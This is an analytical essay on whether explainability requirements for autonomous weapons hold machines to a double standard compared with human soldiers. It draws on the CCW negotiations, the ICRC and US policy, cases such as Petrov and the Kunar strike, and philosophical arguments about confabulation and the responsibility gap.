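# The comparison with human soldiers as an argument against explainability requirements for autonomous weapons

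## What explainability rules ask of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats, humanitarian bodies and campaign groups have argued for more than a decade about how to govern such weapons. Many of their proposals include an explainability requirement, under which an armed force may build or use the weapon only if someone can explain to specified people how it works or what its effects are. Critics object that this holds machines to a stricter standard than soldiers, whose own accounts of why they fired may be wrong. The dispute draws on the law of war, the psychology of self-knowledge and the engineering of machine learning.

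### Weapons that select their own targets

The Pentagon's definition is close to the one above. Its policy describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper reissued in March 2026, also explains how these weapons work. Sensors take readings from the surroundings, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switches the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what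 it will strike, or when, or where.

This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, and so do some of the guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range. A missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked does not. Weapons are harder to classify when a person picks the kind of target and the weapon picks the individual one. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of talks in September 2026, the chair put on record the understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose for itself within a class of targets, whatever its designers meant it for. A particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves does not count as such a class.

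Israel's Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar emitters, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition, according to Just Security. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Both choose their own targets, but it is much harder to explain how newer weapons like the V2U do so.

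That difference is opacity. A decision-maker is opaque when the people who need to follow how it gets from input to decision cannot. A weapon that homes on radar signals is not opaque in this sense. Its computer compares the frequency and rhythm of incoming radio pulses with a stored list of enemy radars, and if they match, the weapon steers towards the source. An engineer wrote that rule and can state it before or after launch. The rule may still be bad. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) cites a report that some radar-hunting munitions cannot recognise civilians standing near the radar. But anyone who reads the rule can see that gap and plan around it.

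Now put a camera on the weapon, and a neural network trained to recognise rocket launchers. Engineers start with a large set of photographs, each labelled "launcher" or "not launcher". The network is a stack of layers of simple units. A unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In a common design, each unit passes its sum to the next layer if the sum is positive and passes zero otherwise. The top layer produces a score for "launcher". The weights begin as random numbers, so the first scores are useless. Training compares each score with the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this until the network sorts the photographs well. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. The finished rule is the whole set of weights, which may number in the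 millions or billions. An engineer can print every weight and every sum that led to a given strike without finding a line that means "it has launch tubes".

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, separates three sources of opacity in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Armed forces keep their systems secret, most people lack the training to understand them, and networks compute in a way that doesn't match how people reason, which leaves even a fully informed expert without an intelligible account. Sullivan thinks this mismatch is the most serious of the three for weapons, and quotes a scholar who holds that no amount of mathematical knowledge would overcome it. That claim is stronger than the argument needs. Engineers can learn a good deal about a network by changing its inputs and observing how the score changes, but they cannot see how it reaches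 a decision by inspecting its mechanism, as they can with the radar-homing weapon.

### Kinds of explanation

People who demand an explanation may want quite different things, for example after a drone with such a network misclassifies a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher and destroys it.

A causal explanation identifies what produced the decision. Here it might be that the pipes pushed the score over the threshold for attack. Engineers can test this by editing the pipes out of the image and running the system again. If the score hardly changes, the pipes were not the cause. The engineers might then find that the sandy background was the cause, because most of the launchers in the training photographs stood on sand.

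A reason-giving explanation cites beliefs, aims and evidence, as people do when asked why they acted. If a soldier had fired at the same truck, he or she might say that it was carrying tubes, that launchers had been using that road all week, and that the orders were to destroy launchers. This account presents the shot as making sense to the soldier, and it gives a listener specific reasons to dispute. It may also be a causal explanation, if those beliefs led to the shot.

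A post hoc explanation can fall under either category. It is any account that a person or program constructs after the decision, and it may not match the cause. The soldier's report that evening is post hoc, and so is a heat map, in which a second program colours the parts of the image that seem to have mattered most to the network. If the heat map highlights the pipes when the network relied on the sand, it is false, however persuasive it looks.

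People can confabulate, which means sincerely giving a false account of their own reasons or actions. Suppose the soldier fired because a comrade had shouted a second earlier, and he noticed the tubes only afterwards. If he then sincerely reports that he fired because of the tubes, he has confabulated, and a listener may have no way to tell that his account is false.

Early accounts of what explainable AI might offer conflated some of these kinds of explanation. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was reviewing the first phase of a programme to build systems that could justify their outputs, either by listing the factors that counted or by marking the decisive features in the data. Salmanowitz imagined a weapon that would report that it had held fire because too many civilians were in the area, and even one that could fire only if its own explanation met preset criteria. Such a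 report has the form of a reason, but it helps a commander only if it also describes what caused the weapon to hold fire, and fluent wording is not evidence that it does.

### What the proposals say

The demand for explanations begins with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including verifying the target. Sullivan argues in a Lieber Institute essay that a commander cannot honestly do any of this with a system whose reasons for selecting targets are hidden, because it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information the system used to identify it or how it weighed that information. The argument is most persuasive for a system that recommends targets to a person, who then has to judge the recommendation. A fully autonomous weapon gives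 the commander no recommendation to judge, and the commander has to assess the attack before launch.

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC paper of March 2026 renews the call, now for weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". The user, above all the commander, must be able to explain these things before activating the weapon. The ICRC reasons that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the individual strike, and so must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. If the weapon's functioning is opaque, the user cannot make that judgment. The weapon's effects are then outside the user's control, and the law already forbids weapons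 whose effects nobody can limit. The paper gives the example of a system in which machine learning keeps changing the functioning after activation.

In the ICRC's argument, explanation is thus largely a means to prediction and control. Someone could accept that argument and still ask whether prediction alone would be enough. A commander who knew from long testing that a weapon strikes only launchers, and who used it in a desert with no farm trucks, could foresee its effects without being able to explain any of its choices.

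American policy applies its requirement earlier, when the weapon is designed. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, calls for weapons built with technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Relevant personnel could include engineers and testers as well as operators. They must be able to explain the technology and the data, which is less than having to explain each strike. The directive's better-known standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, and Just Security reports that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the circumstances.

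The directive's 2023 wording may change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), gives the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated version. Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that the government had not published it by late September.

Article 36, a British group that works on the regulation of weapons, makes the broadest proposal. It borrows the idea of "explicability" from civilian policy on automated decisions, and means by it that a technology's inner workings are intelligible. The group observes that in civilian life the system itself must meet a standard, and people harmed by automated processing are owed a response. Applied to weapons, a legal requirement of explicability would prohibit outright weapons that function in certain ways.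 For the weapons that remained legal, it would give national reviewers, who check a new weapon's legality before the state fields it, something to examine, and it would help those who must later assign blame. The group wants at least the user, the reviewer and whoever judges the aftermath to understand the machine's inner workings. An opaque weapon with an excellent test record might satisfy a rule about foreseeable effects but would have more trouble satisfying this one.

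None of these texts specifies whether the explanation must identify what caused the system's behavior or may simply give reasons for it. Engineers could in principle supply a causal account in terms of weights and pixels, but no commander could use it. A system could also give a commander a clear reason that had nothing to do with the actual cause.

### The drafts in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 the members instructed a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives the history. The Netherlands chaired the group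 and from 2024 circulated successive versions of a "rolling text".

An earlier version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The *Rolling text* (2025) dated 18 December replaces that wording with a measure under which the people responsible for a weapon's use must be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft would also have states provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in what the weapons can and cannot do, but it would not require anyone to be able to explain a target selection.

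The chair took this version to an online consultation with observers on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion and asked for the paragraph to be restored, arguing that the four characteristics are essential to meaningful human control over force.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, welcomes a paragraph in the July draft of the group's report that again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to the ICRC, the requirement now applied to the weapons' operation and functioning, whereas the earlier wording had referred to their effects.

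States then debated the terms in the final session, which began on 31 August. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows that Mexico and Peru supported them, while Australia, Singapore and others wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" in front of them. The British delegate said that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. The delegate also said that engineers use "traceable" to mean that the data and decision logic behind an output can be reconstructed, and that the text could omit the term because it is close to explainability. Of everything under discussion, this definition is the closest to a requirement for causal explanation.

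The group adopted its final report by consensus in the first days of September, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats had earlier spent about 15 hours cutting the text, partly in a closed room with the cameras off. Their deletions included the requirements that systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The word "explainable" had appeared in the same subparagraph as "predictable" and "reliable" and may also have been deleted, but neither NV nor Tan, who summarises the same investigation, mentions it.

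Keeping it would have changed little in law. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations session that the elements create no new obligations and do not require anyone to share source code or training data. Treaty supporters still found some value in the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as falling short of the progress made in the discussions but giving a sufficient basis for negotiations.

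Those negotiations did not follow. At the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states cut back the wording on the last night of talks, as Russia refused to accept "negotiate" and then "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status unsettled. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, explainability requirements for autonomous weapons exist in national policy and in proposals, and whether there should be a binding one is still undecided.

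### Where soldiers come in

These texts do not compare weapons with soldiers. The December draft explicitly places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and the people who must understand the weapon are commanders, operators and reviewers. But autonomous weapons take over a decision that people used to make, such as whether a truck on a road is a target. Armed forces have always sent people to make that decision without first establishing how their brains reach it. When investigators want to know why a soldier fired, they ask the soldier. Proponents of the double-standard argument doubt that the soldier's answer is a true account of how the decision was made. They ask whether soldiers could pass a test that would keep a machine off the battlefield because nobody can give a true account of how it selects its targets.

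## The argument that soldiers are opaque too

Liz O'Sullivan, who quit her job in protest at her employer's work on autonomous weapons, wrote that when people ask why a machine killed someone, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". Molly Kovite, then a senior legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a reserve major in the US Army's legal corps, doubted that soldiers could supply the answer O'Sullivan wanted. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) traces the demand to a belief that commanders, analysts and political leaders can find out why a soldier made a decision and respond, but would lose that insight, and with it control, if an algorithm made the decision. Kovite thinks they have never had as much insight into soldiers' decisions as they suppose.

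Kovite's case depends on the claim that fast, instinctive thinking makes a choice and slower, conscious thinking justifies it afterwards, much as a press secretary defends a decision somebody else made. People can therefore be sincere but wrong when they explain their own decisions. She supports this with laboratory experiments in which people gave confident reasons for their choices without mentioning what had influenced them. But she also reports that people do tend to link a decision to its cause when the cause was noticeable and they find it plausible that it would matter, which limits how much her military examples can prove.

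### What Petrov could explain

Kovite contrasts a former Navy SEAL, who credited his intuition with helping him avoid attacks, with Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who could give clear reasons for his decision. Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, on 26 September 1983, when the system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. He judged the report to be a false alarm, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits that decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation.

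Kovite lists four reasons Petrov had for doubting the warning. Petrov thought it illogical for the United States to attack with only five missiles, he did not yet trust a new system, the message had passed its verification checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar had not confirmed it. But Petrov also told *The Washington Post*, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (reproduced by the National Security Archive). Kovite infers that this feeling probably drove the decision more than any reason Petrov could state.

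Petrov's reasons also varied somewhat between accounts. In *Nuclear War*, an interview for a Danish newspaper (Libak, 2004), he said he had reasoned that the Americans were militant but not suicidal, since a Soviet reply would kill at least half of them. He also recalled that the satellite had just come into view of the line between day and night, which might have upset its calculations. Both accounts mention the small number of missiles and the missing confirmation. Distrust of the new system is harder to reconcile with Libak's version, in which a false alarm seemed completely impossible at that moment because the system had never given one in earnest. The Soviet inquiry reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his log as the regulations required, so there was no proper record from that night to check his later accounts against.

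Petrov's case is weaker evidence of confabulation than Kovite suggests. Honest memories shift over twenty years. His gut feeling may have been how it felt to notice that five missiles made no sense. The count of five on the warning screen was also a noticeable and plausible influence, the kind Kovite says people report correctly. The case does show that nobody, including Petrov, could say how much each consideration contributed. No investigator could rerun the night with fifty missiles on the screen, or with a calmer officer on duty. The Soviet Union had left a judgment of this importance to a man without anyone being able to trace how he reached it, and it is hard to see what else it could have done.

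### The strike in Kunar

In the stronger example, which comes from CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, the soldiers were wrong. On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar province, Afghanistan, watched four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks, perhaps to improve a fighting position. Attackers had used a nearby position before, and the soldiers had come under attack every day of the previous week. None of the four wore the traditional headscarves of Afghan women, so the soldiers took them for men. One had what looked like a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence.

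An hour later the district police reported that the attack had killed one girl and wounded four. The girls were between 6 and 17 years old and had been gathering grass for their animals, cutting it with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

If an investigator asked one of the soldiers why the unit fired, the soldier could answer at once that men were digging on a ridge near an old attack position, that one of them had a rifle, and that the unit was expecting an attack. This is about as good as a reason-giving explanation gets. On Kovite's reading, though, it doesn't explain why the soldier saw men and a rifle.

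She points to two biases. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a week of attacks supplies vivid examples. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A little arithmetic shows how they work together. The odds that a group is hostile, after a soldier has seen some piece of evidence, should be

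odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the group is hostile than if it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five groups seen digging on that ridge over the past year were fighters, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Suppose also that a long object on someone's back is three times as likely with fighters as with farmers. The odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent. Now let the week's attacks make it feel as though four in five such groups are fighters. The same object gives odds of 12 to 1, about 92 per cent. If expectation also turns a doubtful shape into a definite rifle, so that the soldier treats it as ten times as likely with fighters, the odds reach 40 to 1. At 43 per cent and at 98 per cent the soldier would cite the same evidence, a weapon on someone's back. The biases change the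 weights, and the weights do not appear in the explanation.

The diagnosis is Kovite's own, since CNA names no biases in its account of the strike. The soldiers knew that they were expecting an attack, so not everything was hidden from them. Daily attacks are evidence that another is coming, so the soldiers were right to think an attack more likely, and nobody has the figures to show how far they overestimated the odds. Kovite also says that a well-designed algorithm would have weighed longer-term data and might have noticed signs that the soldiers missed, but this is conjecture. Her reading of the soldiers is plausible without it. Misidentification was also common, accounting for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA.

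In another of Kovite's cases, someone asked for the reason before the attack. In 2015 an American gunship was about to strike a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, which its crew had mistaken for a similarly shaped building held by the Taliban. One of the crew wondered whether the people outside might be civilians. The man directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. His answer assumed that this was the right compound, which was what the crew member had questioned. The strike killed about 40 civilians. Kovite attributes the circular answer to people's limited insight into their own reasoning, which keeps them from noticing such shortcuts.

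### Reasons instead of mechanisms

A more general version of the argument comes from civilian life. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), the philosopher John Zerilli, the computer scientist Alistair Knott, the philosopher James Maclaurin and the legal scholar Colin Gavaghan had in mind software that helps to decide on bail, parole and loans. They object to proposals that overseers must be able to inspect a system's inner workings. A committee of the British House of Lords, for instance, wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in some fields, even if those systems were less accurate.

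A sentencing judge may list the factors that counted and even say which counted most, but how the judge's brain weighted them remains unknown. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then search the precedents for a justification. Prejudicial publicity affects even judges who try hard to be impartial, much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts might be expected to catch such problems, but they don't review large areas of judges' discretion. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people give reasons for a decision without revealing the process that led to it, and that reasons are usually enough.

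The paper explains why they are enough by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three stances for explaining or predicting what something does. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry. The design stance looks at how a thing's parts work together and what they are for. A child can use it to operate a video recorder without knowing any electronics. The intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. If Mary stays at home on Saturday evening because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons fully explain her choice for most purposes, and a list of her brain states would explain it less well.

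All three stances apply to the farm truck whose irrigation pipes look like launch tubes. From the physical stance, a soldier's shot at the truck is a series of chemical signals between nerve cells, and a weapon's is a pattern of voltages on a chip. From the design stance, the explanation is how human vision picks out long cylinders, or how the network's layers and training photographs led it to do so. From the intentional stance, the soldier believed that the truck was a launcher and wanted to destroy launchers. Armed forces have always accepted intentional explanations from soldiers. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people justify their actions to one another at this level, and that when a machine takes over such decisions, they should be explained at the same level and no deeper.

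A network does not obviously have beliefs to report, so the paper proposes the nearest equivalent. A second program can query the system with many slightly altered versions of a case and record how the output changes. A simple pattern may hold for cases close to the original even if the network as a whole is very complicated. The program can then list the main factors and whether each counted for or against the result, or name the change that would have reversed it. The paper gives examples from car insurance, such as telling a driver that less night driving would have earned the cheapest rate. For the farm truck, the program might report that the pipes counted heavily towards firing, and that the weapon would not have fired if they had been half as long.

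Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, raises the difficulty that many philosophers deny that present algorithms have an intentional level. Zerilli and colleagues partly anticipate this by allowing that a computer's counterparts to beliefs may be elements of a programming language. I don't think the dispute matters much, because a list of factors is useful whether or not anyone calls it a set of beliefs.

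Applying an argument about bail hearings to targeting requires care, because the explanations serve different people. A defendant wants reasons in order to accept the decision or appeal it. In targeting, the explanation goes to commanders, weapons reviewers and investigators rather than to the people in the truck, and some of those who receive it want to prevent a similar strike. An engineer with that job may need to know about the sand in the training photographs, which is a design-level matter. Zerilli and colleagues observe that an explanation can satisfy one audience and fail another. They also hold that the standard should rise with the stakes, whoever decides, so a decision to kill should receive the strictest scrutiny whether a soldier or a machine makes it. Their assumption that algorithms have fewer built-in biases than people excludes tools designed to inflict harm, and their example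 is lethal autonomous weapons.

### Two premises and a conclusion

The philosopher Scott Hill has reduced the argument to three lines. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, writes of opaque AI and human decision-makers in general. For weapons and soldiers, the double-standard argument becomes:

1. Opaque autonomous weapons are at least as transparent as soldiers.
2. If they are at least as transparent as soldiers, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
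3. Therefore it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Kovite's examples help the first premise by lowering the level of transparency a machine has to reach, but they cannot show that any given weapon reaches it. A weapon that leaves behind only a crater is less transparent than the soldiers in Kunar, who could say what they thought they saw. Hill supplies the missing claim that designers can make an opaque system transparent in every way that people are. On that reading, the first premise covers only weapons that have some means of giving reasons.

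The second premise is that soldiers are transparent enough to make these decisions, and the argument for it is that armed forces already trust them to do so. Vaassen reports a parallel in medicine, where doctors prescribe common treatments whose mechanisms neither they nor researchers fully understand. If the premise is right and machines are at least as transparent as soldiers, then machines are transparent enough too.

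The algebra works only if t is the same for soldiers and machines. Armed forces may accept a small t for soldiers because of other things they know about soldiers or can do to them. Hill rejects the second premise for roughly this reason, arguing that the hidden processes in machines are less uniform and more dangerous than those in people. A defender of the argument can fairly ask critics to name a difference other than being a machine that raises t, and to show that it would still matter if a person had it.

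### The idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, suspects that many critics have never closely examined the human side of the comparison. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he says they compare machines with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and does what he intends. He is criticizing the claim that only people can comply with the law of war, but his criticism also applies to demands for explanation, because a soldier like that would also know why he fired.

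Human Rights Watch imagined a soldier who meets children playing with toy guns, recognises their mother's fear and holds his fire. In Heller's more likely version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has just lost a close friend and is surrounded by fighting, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex. CNA describes real cases in which soldiers misjudged people. An observer at the 2017 Geneva talks worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent combatant was mentally ill, but American soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed to threaten them and were later found to be mentally ill or impaired.

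Heller sorts the limits on human judgment into five groups:

- **Cognitive biases.** Operators of Patriot air-defence systems had to decide whether aircraft on a screen were hostile. Misleading information caused more errors when it came early in an aircraft's track than when it came late. In another experiment, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.
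- **Physiological limits.** Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants.
- **Situational constraints.** Noise, heat and time pressure all make soldiers less accurate.
- **Negative emotions.** When researchers made police officers anxious, their wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent.
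- **Social biases.** Members of a close-knit group under threat tend to seek agreement and neglect other explanations of what they see.

Heller adds that attempts to train these biases away have mostly disappointed.

Much of this is evidence of error, not opacity, since an exhausted soldier who misses can say that he was exhausted. The Patriot experiment comes closer to showing opacity, which the double-standard argument depends on. Two operators could see the same facts about an aircraft in a different order and reach opposite decisions as a result. Each could truthfully list the facts, but probably neither would mention the order. As Heller describes the experiment, the researchers counted errors and did not ask the operators to explain their decisions, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that the explanations would leave out the order.

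### Why other people seem easier to understand

If people are this opaque, it is odd that they seem so much less mysterious than algorithms. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues proposed an explanation and tested it in online experiments. Young (2022) describes the experiments for the British Psychological Society in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*.

The first experiment used three decisions: whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed disease, and whom to hire after a video interview. Some participants read that a human expert would decide and others that an algorithm would, and they rated how well they understood the process. In all three cases, ratings were higher for the human. The researchers asked another group to explain how the expert or algorithm would make the decision before giving a rating. Trying to explain something tends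 to show people how little they know about it, and here it lowered ratings for both. The drop was larger for the human expert, and in some cases the gap between human and algorithm disappeared.

Bonezzi's team thought that people fill in an expert's reasoning with their own, and tested this in two further experiments. When participants were told that laypeople can easily judge the risk of reoffending, they felt they understood the human expert better, but their sense of understanding the algorithm did not change. Participants who were asked to reflect on how they differed from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less, but reflecting on how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. Both results fit the idea that people project their own thinking onto other people much more than onto machines.

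These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision-maker, not how much explanation they would demand, so the link to a double standard is the researchers' interpretation. It is a reasonable one, since people rarely ask for an explanation they think they already have. None of the scenarios involved soldiers. An officer who has stood watch on a ridge like the one in Kunar might find the soldiers' account convincing because the same fears would have shaped what he saw. But shared experience can also make projection accurate, and these experiments cannot show whether his would be. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that holding algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people may harm society. Young replies that this depends on showing that the algorithms are more accurate, and thinks such evidence would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

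### What should happen to the requirement

If soldiers are as opaque as all this suggests, a government could drop its explainability requirement for weapons, lower it to a standard soldiers can meet, or keep it in the hope that machines will do better.

The comparison with soldiers gives little support for dropping the explainability requirement. Soldiers have to say why they fired, even if their explanations are incomplete, so equal treatment would require some explanation of the weapon's actions too. An argument for abolishing the requirement needs a further claim, such as that a good record of hitting the right targets makes explanation unnecessary. CNA urges diplomats to concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks instead of on process. Someone could extend that advice to explanations, but it does not depend on soldiers being opaque.

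Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to the kind of explanation of algorithmic decisions that we expect from humans. They object only to requiring that it cover the system's inner workings. For a weapon, the explanation would be a usable account of which features of the target affected the decision and how much. A rule that reviewers must be able to follow the network's inner workings, as Article 36 proposes, would go too far by this standard.

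Kovite accepts the same comparison but favours explainable machines. She notes that drivers who overrule their navigation system often end up in a traffic jam because they cannot tell whether they or the machine is wrong. An explanation would help them decide whether to follow it. She hopes DARPA's research on explainable AI will provide the same help on the battlefield, and thinks such systems might become more transparent than people and therefore easier to correct. The soldiers in Kunar could not examine how much weight they had given to a week of attacks, but engineers might be able to find and remove the corresponding fault in a machine.

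Kovite also quotes a warning from a paper in DARPA's programme against simplified explanations that win trust while hiding a system's faults, and remarks that this fairly describes how people explain themselves. If she is right, a weapon that met only the human standard would have the same problem. After another strike on a group of girls, it could report "men, digging, rifle", which would be as sensible and as unhelpful as the soldiers' own report. Dennett, whose stances Zerilli and colleagues use to argue for the human standard, agrees with Kovite on this point. Big Think's *Even AI Creators Don't Understand How Complex AI Works* quotes him as saying that if a system cannot explain itself better than people can, "then don't trust it".

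Zerilli and colleagues accepted that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified where machines could far surpass people. They did not apply this to transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms had more potential for transparency than people. Kovite argued this the following year. Her argument depends on DARPA's research succeeding, and if machines' explanations turn out to be no truer than soldiers', she has no reason to prefer them.

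## The reply that a soldier can be made to answer

A critic of the double-standard argument can accept that nobody can trace how a soldier came to fire, and still refuse to treat machines the same way. An armed force can question the soldier, judge what he says and punish him, and for these critics this answerability makes his opacity tolerable. When a weapon chooses the target, the armed force cannot question or punish the person who made the choice, because no person did. A level of transparency that is enough in a soldier may therefore be too little in a machine, which would defeat the argument's second premise.

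The reply combines several claims that don't all need the same evidence. A soldier may deserve blame for a wrongful killing without being able to explain it. A soldier may also be able to give good reasons for the killing that played no part in the decision. And giving reasons may change how a soldier acts in the future, whether or not those reasons explain the earlier decision.

### Someone to blame

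In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an artificially intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction, had full knowledge of the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

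If the programmers warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it out takes on that risk. Even if they gave no warning, a machine that learns from experience may come to act in ways they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is a more natural person to blame, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's order doesn't determine what it attacks, and punishing the officer becomes unfair. To punish the machine itself, people would have to be able to make it suffer, and to feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition, and points out that people would have to care about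 losing such a machine as much as about the death of a soldier.

Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Sparrow's closest human parallel is the child soldier, who acts too independently for the adults in charge to control but is too young to bear the blame. Sparrow thinks the gap makes such weapons unethical, because an army owes its enemies at least that someone can answer for their deaths, and the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that would make this the usual outcome.

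Sparrow's argument hardly depends on opacity. He supplies the aircraft's reasons in his example, and a perfect account of them would still leave no one to punish. If Sparrow is right, armed forces should not use these weapons at all, even with an explainability requirement. The argument also depends on machines having something like aims of their own. Sparrow allows that existing weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and a network that mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes is much closer to a stray shell than to the imagined aircraft. Heller goes further and says that autonomous weapons make no decisions. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, and those people decided to kill. On that view, a commander who releases the weapon despite a known risk of error can fairly be blamed for the error.

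A commander might also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. This partly answers the charge of unfairness, since the officer has agreed to it. The relatives would know who was responsible for the death, but not the reason for it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries that commanders will instead use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment. An officer who can truthfully say that nobody understands how the weapon picks its targets already has such a pretext.

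### Someone to question

Answering for an act takes more than being convicted of it, because a court can convict a person who never speaks. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, takes it to imply a relation between people, in which one person answers when others address him. An investigator can ask the soldier who destroyed the farm truck why he did not wait, whether he considered that the tubes might be pipes, and what would have made him hold his fire. The soldier can defend the shot or concede that his reasons were weak.

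Confabulation weakens this reply less than one might expect. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) draws on the philosophy of action to distinguish motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not they moved anyone. Explaining a decision requires the motivating reasons, but normative reasons are enough to justify it. If the soldier fired because a comrade shouted, "it was carrying tubes" is false as an explanation. An investigator can still judge, without knowing what moved the soldier, whether the tubes, the week's launcher traffic on that road and the orders justified firing.

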